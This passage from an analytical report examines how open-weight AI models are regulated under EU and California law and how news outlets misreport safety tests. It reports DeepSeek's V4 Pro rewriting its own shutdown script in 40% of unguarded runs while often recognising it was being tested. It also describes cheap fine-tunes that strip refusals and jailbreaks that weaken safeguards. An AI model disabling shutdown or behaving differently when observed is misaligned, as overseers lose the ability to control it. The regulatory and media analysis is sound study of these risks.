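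A model's heritage matters because its refusal behavior can come from another model that helped train it. Meta discloses that it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, which means it used the larger model's outputs to help train the smaller one. Many developers don't disclose such links in any standard form, so an integrator may believe it is comparing two independent models when their refusal behavior comes from the same source.

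For a fine-tuned derivative, the card would be even more useful if it gave scores on the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning. A company choosing between the two function-calling models in Han and Takahashi's study could then have seen that one had lost 1.1 points and the other 5.7. The card would also describe the test method, so the company could repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model on its own data.

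## What European and American law asks of the model and of its users

Meta recommends guardrails to the companies that build on Llama, but it can rarely check whether they add any. Regulators have stronger powers. The European Union can fine a model's developer, and its rules cover some of what other people may do with the weights. In 2024, California nearly made developers responsible for modified copies of their models, but the law it passed a year later relies mainly on disclosure.

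### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and it may contain such a model. The developer who puts a model on the EU market is the model's "provider". A company that builds a product around the model is usually the provider of the system, and its duties depend on what the product is for. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model has both sets of duties.

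The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading weights to a public site for download as putting a model on the market. The developer, not the hosting site, is then the provider. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission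 can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. But the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for an exception. A low harm rate, with or without guardrails, therefore doesn't change the model's legal class. This approach makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

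Training compute is a crude measure of danger, though. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they performed about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. On these assumptions, the presumption would not cover a model that OpenAI considered worth a worst-case study. The true total may be higher, because computing used to generate unpublished training data also counts.

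### Where the open-source exemption stops

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to integrators, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety duties by publishing the weights.

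The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may restrict dangerous uses if the limits are proportionate and don't discriminate, but extra terms for companies with many users disqualify the model. Llama's licence has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, so Llama probably doesn't qualify. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence fits the conditions better.

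A company that builds on an exempt open-weight model has to supply its own guardrails, but it has no right to the documentation that the provider of a closed model would have to give it. The developer must still publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of integrating it. A model card with only a general warning about harmful content might meet this requirement.

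### What has applied since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office has had full powers of enforcement and investigation since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The office can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would stop official distribution of an open-weight model, but existing copies would keep working.

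Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delay covers Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review points out that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. For now, the law requires more of the developers of the largest models than of many integrators who put models to sensitive uses, so the integrator claim has less legal force.

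The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, and others that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its explanatory text that providers should guard against foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A provider therefore has to prepare for ordinary jailbreaks, but probably not for every retrained copy. A user who deliberately bypasses the safeguards to make such material also breaks the ban.

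The word "significant" leaves room for dispute, because a fine-tune that removes refusals costs little but has a large effect. A provider's duties after someone reports a circumvention also depend on how it released the system, and the explanatory text gives open-source releases as an example. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it hardly affects text-only models, but it divides responsibility between provider and user more clearly than the general rules do.

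### The claims in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the French developer Mistral committed to the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make the code generally valid across the EU.

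Several clauses go beyond the behaviour of the released checkpoint.

| What signatories undertake | Closest claim |
|---|---|
| Make safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks | Default-behaviour, or guarded-deployment for a hosted service |
| Make safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning attacks | Modification |
| Take the release and distribution strategy into account | Determines which claims matter |
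| Match the skill of relevant misusers when testing what the model can do | Modification |
| Test with the tools and software that the model is likely to have in use | Guarded-deployment and integrator, in part |
| Show that a model is similar to, or safer than, a safe reference model | A comparison, which may support any of the four |

The clause on release strategy matters most for open weights. A developer that offers only an API may be able to rely on input and output filters. If it also publishes the weights, it needs either safeguards that survive modification or evidence that the model isn't dangerous enough to need them. The code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safety measure.

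The code doesn't specify an attack budget for fine-tuning. Signatories must test against attackers as capable as the misusers in their own risk scenarios, so a developer that assumes a weak attacker can run a weak test. For theft of unreleased weights, by contrast, the European Commission defines one type of attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for attackers who modify a model would make developers' results much easier to compare.

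When signatories assess risk, "model" normally includes versions with few or no safeguards. They must report both the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, much as Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with and without guardrails. Reporting both makes it harder to present a result obtained with safeguards as a fact about the weights. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

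The rule on reference models resembles the comparisons that Thinking Machines and DeepSeek made, but it is stricter. A developer may skip some steps, including outside testing, if its new model is as safe as a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer also needs enough information about the reference model to assess it, which a rival's published weights alone may not provide.

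Risk can rise gradually when each developer compares its model only with the last one. Requiring a full assessment limits this rise. The exception for older models gives weaker protection, since some may never have been thoroughly assessed, but it does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission uses the computing spent on the modification, and draws the line at one third of what the original model took to train. Let F₀ be the original training compute and F₁ the compute used for the modification. The modifier becomes a provider if:

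F₁ > F₀ ÷ 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and someone removes its refusals by training it on a million tokens, a generous estimate. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^17 operations, so they could do it more than 16 million times before reaching the threshold.

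The table adds an attacker with $1 million for computing, the lower end of the budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. It assumes the same chip speed as before and a rental price of $2 per H100-hour.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the line | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 6 × 10^17 | 0.000006% | Under $1 |
| A $1 million retraining effort | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | $1 million |
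| Becoming the provider | 10^25 | 100% | About $14 million |

Even an attacker who spends heavily to make the model more dangerous would stay well below the regulatory threshold. Editing the weights directly may require no training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the modifications that matter most for safety are too small to reach the threshold.

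A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that a small change shouldn't burden them with all of a provider's duties. That is reasonable for a company that teaches a model its product names. Compute is also easier to calculate than a change in risk, though the Commission accepts that few current modifications use enough to reach the threshold.

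The one-third rule is only an indicator, however, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Removing refusals could arguably change a model's systemic risk significantly, regardless of how much compute it takes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, a modifier without the developer's figure would become a provider after spending about $4.6 million instead of $14 million. Developers who publish their training compute therefore help the companies that build on their models.

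The original developer does not become the provider of every small derivative. The European Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's risk. By the same logic, the provider of a model with systemic risk should still foresee a fine-tune that takes little compute and removes refusals, and consider it before release. The code's clause on fine-tuning attacks supports this reading.

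Responsibility for a small harmful derivative is therefore divided. The original developer may have to show that it assessed and reduced the risk in advance. The person who made the derivative has no duties as a model provider, but may have duties as the provider or user of a system. Gomes adds that companies which deploy modified models can face claims under the EU's revised product liability rules. Those rules do little about an anonymous hobbyist who posts a modified model for free, or a criminal who keeps one private.

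### California's two bills

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train.

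SB 1047 counted unmodified copies of a model as derivatives, along with copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who used more than that, and spent over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The EU threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute, which for a model trained with 10^26 operations is about 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as the bill's. For modifications below the threshold, SB 1047 expressly kept the original developer responsible, while the EU guidelines mainly establish that the modifier is not a provider.

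Of the laws and bills discussed here, SB 1047 came closest to requiring a modification claim. A developer who had taken reasonable care would have met its standard even if some derivatives turned out to be harmful. Courts would have had to decide how large an attack budget a careful developer should consider. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled, so they could have released the weights and still complied.

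Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to the view that safety isn't a property of the model. It is more persuasive for a recruitment tool than for help with a biological weapon, which is dangerous in almost any setting.

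California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no comparable duty of care for derivatives. Developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new model, including one that others can copy and modify. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

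SB 53 lets developers choose which of the four claims to make, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested only a guarded service and then called its downloadable weights safe from catastrophic misuse could in principle violate the law. Large developers therefore have a reason to specify which version they tested.

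### Federal testing without approval

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, published a report on open weights in 2024. Its *Public Safety* section accepted that open weights make safeguards easier to remove, but judged the marginal risk unclear for both weapons and cyberattacks. The full report advised the government to gather evidence and prepare to act, but not to restrict open weights at that stage.

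Some of NTIA's evidence is now out of date. NTIA wrote that no model then available gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than open sources on the internet did. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its models as High risk in biology. NTIA also thought that AI models might merely continue existing trends in hacking, which has been harder to defend since GLM-5.3 came out.

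The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and treated the decision to release one as fundamentally the developer's. CAISI, the federal testing centre, works with American developers through voluntary agreements and also tests foreign open-weight models. It has no power to approve or forbid a release, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were public. A CAISI test can be good evidence for a safety claim, but a developer who presents it as government approval misdescribes it.

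### Whether developers should answer for derivatives

The best reason to hold developers answerable is that they make the last decision that can affect every copy. Before release they can filter the training data, test modified versions, delay the release or keep the weights private, but afterwards they can do very little. They can also predict in general terms what people will do with the model, even if they can't identify who will do it. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. The people who make such versions are often anonymous and could seldom pay for serious damage.

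Developers can reply that the harm requires another person's deliberate choice, and that the number of possible derivatives is unlimited. Someone might combine the weights with data or tools that did not exist at release. Strict liability would make even a careful developer pay for harm caused by any derivative. A university or small company might then stop publishing weights, while a large company could afford the risk.

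A rule that discouraged all derivatives would also discourage some safety work. NTIA gives the example of an integrator who fine-tunes a model for online therapy and adds filters for harmful mental-health content that the original developer might not have considered.

A standard of reasonable care avoids the worst of both positions. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Let K be the cost, L the loss if the harm occurs, and Δp the reduction in its probability. Skipping the precaution is careless if:

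K < Δp × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of testing and filtering costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so the developer should do the work. If attackers could easily switch to an equally capable public model, the same work might lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, and the expected saving would be $500,000, less than the cost. What counts as reasonable care therefore depends partly on marginal risk, which creates a problem because each developer can point to the others' models to justify doing less.

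Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict access to open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people may move to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. Many countries also have few other ways to run advanced AI under their own control. Researchers cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced models need.

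The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled chips into forbidden markets, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but they don't measure whether withholding a particular set of weights led to more harm. The argument is much weaker for a model with a new dangerous ability than for ordinary models, because attackers can't switch to an equivalent model if nobody has released one.

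Gomes also notes that people have removed safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services, so withholding weights doesn't fully solve the problem, though it lets the developer screen the training data and close accounts. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips instead, such as recording training runs and limiting unverified computing jobs. That might catch a very large retraining effort. But the fine-tuning that removes refusals uses so little computing power that it would fall below any limit high enough for ordinary work, just as it falls below the EU's threshold.

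### Tiered release

Several proposals would replace the choice between open and closed with graded levels of access. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Writing in Transformer, the same researchers suggest stricter conditions for more capable models. Some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, as is already the case with some medical databases.

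This would help a hospital or university that needs to run a powerful model on its own machines. It would also give developers time to find problems before a full release. The European Commission allows reasonable user verification under an open-source licence if it doesn't discriminate unfairly. Limiting the model to approved purposes would be harder to reconcile with the EU's open-source exemption, which generally requires the licence to permit any use.

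Every verified user holds a complete copy of the weights. If each of n users independently has a probability p of leaking the weights or having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, an invented figure, that chance is 18% for 20 users and over 99% for 500. A restricted tier with hundreds of members may therefore delay public release by only a year or so, and developers should test the model as if anyone might eventually modify it.

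## How news reports use the word

Few people will read an 84-page risk assessment. Most learn from a news report whether a model is safe, and often only from its headline, which has room for one finding but seldom for the conditions of the test. This section compares a small sample of articles chosen because they use "safe" in different ways, so it can't show how common any mistake is.

### One shutdown test, several reports

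In Concordia AI's test, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Readers need both figures, or at least one figure and whether it was measured with guardrails.

The South China Morning Post reported the assessment on 28 November. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa* (2026) reproduces the newspaper's headline, "DeepSeek is China's latest developer to worry about losing control of AI". The headline is about the company's state of mind, not the model, so it contains no figure and none of the four claims. The main sign of worry is that DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but a developer might also commission one to reassure customers. Stan reports in The Next Web that DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. Loss of control was only one of five areas tested, and Concordia AI's main concerns were about misuse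 in two others, cyberattacks and biology.

The Next Web's headline is also about escape from human control and has no figure either. Stan describes the shutdown result in one sentence, writing that the model resisted attempts to shut it down "in some tests". Europa Press' *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* (2026) uses almost the same words. "Some" is true of both 12% and 40%, but readers can't tell from it which configuration the testers used, or that guardrails lowered the rate by 28 percentage points.

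Both articles then link the weak safeguards to the open weights. Stan writes that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards, and that this is a particular risk because anyone can download and change V4 Pro. Europa Press contrasts the model with American ones, most of which are closed. But Concordia AI did not retrain the model, so its evidence is about jailbreaks, though a reader of either article could easily take it for evidence about modification.

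Le Monde Informatique opens with a different result, the drop of 40 to 65 points in V4 Pro's safety scores under jailbreaks. The article makes clear that the question is whether a model's built-in safeguards are enough. It is written for companies that host models themselves, so it covers the configuration most relevant to its readers. The headline is less careful because it presents the result as a test of the guardrails of open-weight models in general, although a closed model with poor refusals would have the same weakness.

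A picture caption in the same article also goes a little too far in describing V4 Pro's protections as losing most of their effectiveness under attack. A 65-point drop is more than half of any score out of 100, but the smallest drop, 40 points, is more than half only if the score started below 80, so the caption may be wrong about that area.

Of these headlines, only the one on Faisal's article for Paktechstan, a much smaller outlet, includes the 40%: "DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script in 40% of Safety Tests". It omits the configuration, and "safety tests" could mean all 36 evaluations instead of the relevant cases in one of them. But the rest of the article gives a good account of the test. The line below the headline specifies unguarded tests, and the article includes the 12%. Faisal also explains that 40% is not the share of everyday interactions in which the model would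 resist being switched off, and notes that the public summary doesn't give the number of cases.

Faisal adds that the model showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 80% of the unguarded runs. If both percentages describe the same 100 runs, at least 20 of the 40 script rewrites happened in runs where the model showed these signs. In the 20 runs without them, it may have rewritten the script every time or never. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what V4 Pro would do if it believed the situation was real.

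Faisal makes one mistake about configuration, writing that anyone who downloads the weights can "strip the guardrails away", when a downloaded copy has no guardrails. An integrator who believed this claim might expect an untouched copy to have the 12% rate, but the 40% rate is the better estimate.

Techkoll avoids this mistake by linking the risk to using V4 Pro as an open model without external guardrails. Its article, which it labels as written by AI and reviewed by a named editor, ends with an unusual and helpful comparison of the South China Morning Post's emphasis with Concordia AI's. But it leaves out the shutdown result.

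### How the source contributed

Concordia AI's own summary made some of these mistakes easy by using "guardrails" for two different things. It describes testing how well "the model's guardrails" withstand attack and running the model with and without "additional guardrails". A journalist reading both phrases could reasonably conclude that the protection comes with the model and that somebody has to remove it.

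The summary also describes V4 Pro as rewriting shutdown scripts "to avoid being shut down", which attributes a motive to the model. The word "resisted" in the news reports suggests the same motive. According to Faisal, the researchers caution against reading the behaviour as intent, so the summary would have been more accurate if it had reported only that the model disabled the script.

The order of the figures matters too. Concordia AI puts the 40% in the main part of the sentence and the 12% in brackets at the end, where an editor short of space will cut first. The phrase "in unguarded tests" does come before both numbers. The summary also states plainly that the model's safety depends on how people deploy it, which would have been a good opening for any of these articles.

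Headlines about Fangcun AI's shutdown test in October, on a different DeepSeek model, similarly omit details given in the text. AsiaOne's headline mentions only "safety gaps", while the first sentence adds that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, explains only in the opening paragraph that the 39% rate occurred when the model had received just a warning, and that the rate was far lower when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Someone who saw Blanco's headline in October and Faisal's in November could easily mistake the 39% and 40% figures for results of the same experiment.

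### What explainers mean by "vulnerable"

General explainers are harder to get right because they describe a whole class of models. In CBS News' October 2026 headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, "manipulation" could mean retraining a model or jailbreaking it. The headline is right if the word means retraining, but if it means jailbreaking, the answer depends on the model, as the wide range of scores in Thinking Machines Lab's comparison suggests.

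The article opens with the misuse of a closed model, Claude. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic said it blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This case supports the headline's point about oversight, because the developer of a downloaded model would have had no account to block, but it doesn't support "more vulnerable". It also suggests that a guarded-deployment claim about Claude should allow for some misuse before Anthropic notices it.

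The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes open-weight models more precisely, as "harder to safeguard, because they can be shared and modified arbitrarily without oversight". This is about as long as the CBS headline, but it gives the cause and doesn't imply that every open-weight model is easy to jailbreak.

Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Scientific American, September 2026) separates the claims well. Hall explains that companies with closed models can restrict how people use them and update the safeguards (guarded deployment), while users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards (modification). Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addresses marginal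 risk, arguing that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere.

Hall attributes each argument to a particular person, so a reader can disagree with one and accept another. The emphasis on the surrounding system could still mislead an integrator who is choosing a model, because the model mattered much more than the agent software in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Many people face this choice. Hall cites a Mozilla report's finding that seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models.

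Articles for business readers tend to make the integrator claim. IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* suggests that cheaper models might suit some companies "as long as the right security measures are in place". *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) advises organisations to develop their governance in step with deployment. Both are right to address the company that will run the model, but IT Brew's "the right security measures" is as vague as Meta's "as required".

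### Weak safeguards and open weights in coverage of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 reported that testers easily got past the model's safeguards and that anyone can download it. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, conflates these two facts. The Tom's Hardware headline mentions "weak safeguards on open-weight AI". A reader could conclude that the safeguards are weak because the weights are open, or that all open-weight models have weak safeguards. Anthropic contributed to this confusion by using the ambiguous phrase "without meaningful safeguards".

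ITPro's *The risks of open source AI models* reports a similar finding about DeepSeek. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found DeepSeek much easier to jailbreak than other models and blames a lack of "essential guardrails". The article is about open models in general, but this weakness belongs to one developer's model. ITPro sensibly introduces the finding by saying that some open models pose more risk than others.

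Judging by the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review separates the issues better. It treats as one concern that a downloaded model lacks filters and that access to it can't be revoked, and it treats retraining as another. It reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain "a safe open model" to comply with harmful requests.

In that phrase, "safe" can mean only that the checkpoint refuses harmful requests by default. Few people would ordinarily call something safe if a stranger could easily make it dangerous. "A model that refuses harmful requests" would have been clearer. According to the summary, Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because people can download and modify it. That leaves out the model's skill at hacking, without which the open weights would matter much less.

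### The wording compared

Most of these reports say that a model is not safe, so the table lists the claim each wording appears to make or deny, and then what the evidence supports.

| Report | Wording | Claim implied | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post, via Techkoll | "DeepSeek is China's latest developer to worry about losing control of AI" | None of the four | Default-behaviour and guarded-deployment claims about V4 Pro, each with its own rate |
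| Stan | "in some tests it resisted attempts to shut it down" | Denies a default-behaviour or guarded-deployment claim, without specifying which | Denies both if the threshold is below 12%, and only the default-behaviour claim if it is from 12% to just under 40% |
| Le Monde Informatique | Guardrails of open-weight models put to the test (translated) | Questions the default-behaviour claim for open-weight models in general | Denies it for V4 Pro when the inputs include jailbreaks |
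| Faisal, headline | "Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script in 40% of Safety Tests" | Denies every safety claim about V4 Pro | Denies the default-behaviour claim; the guarded rate was 12% |
| CBS News | "more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight" | Denies the modification claim, and perhaps the default-behaviour claim | Denies the modification claim where safety depends on refusals |
| Hall, quoting Ghosh | "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model" | Guarded-deployment and integrator claims | The same, although the choice of model still matters |
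| IT Brew | "as long as the right security measures are in place" | Integrator claim | None until someone lists and tests the measures |
| Ahmed, headline | "weak safeguards on open-weight AI" | Denies the default-behaviour claim for open-weight models in general | Denies it for GLM-5.3 on cyberattacks |
| *Media Monitor* | "downloaded models have no such filters and access cannot be revoked" | A guarded-deployment claim does not carry over to a download | The same |

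### Two headlines rewritten

The quoted part of Faisal's headline has 13 words. This version also has 13:

> DeepSeek's V4 Pro blocked 40% of test shutdowns without guardrails, 12% with them

It gives both rates and makes clear that they come from shutdown tests. It is arguably also the better story, because it includes something an integrator can act on. It doesn't mention that the model often recognised the test, so the article has to include that.

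The CBS headline has 12 words before "Here's what to know". A version with 13 would be:

> Users can remove open-weight AI models' safeguards, and developers cannot monitor downloaded copies

This replaces "manipulation" with the specific thing people can do to the model and specifies whose oversight is missing. "Can lack oversight" was true but left that out, which matters because a company that runs its own copy can still monitor how its staff and customers use it.
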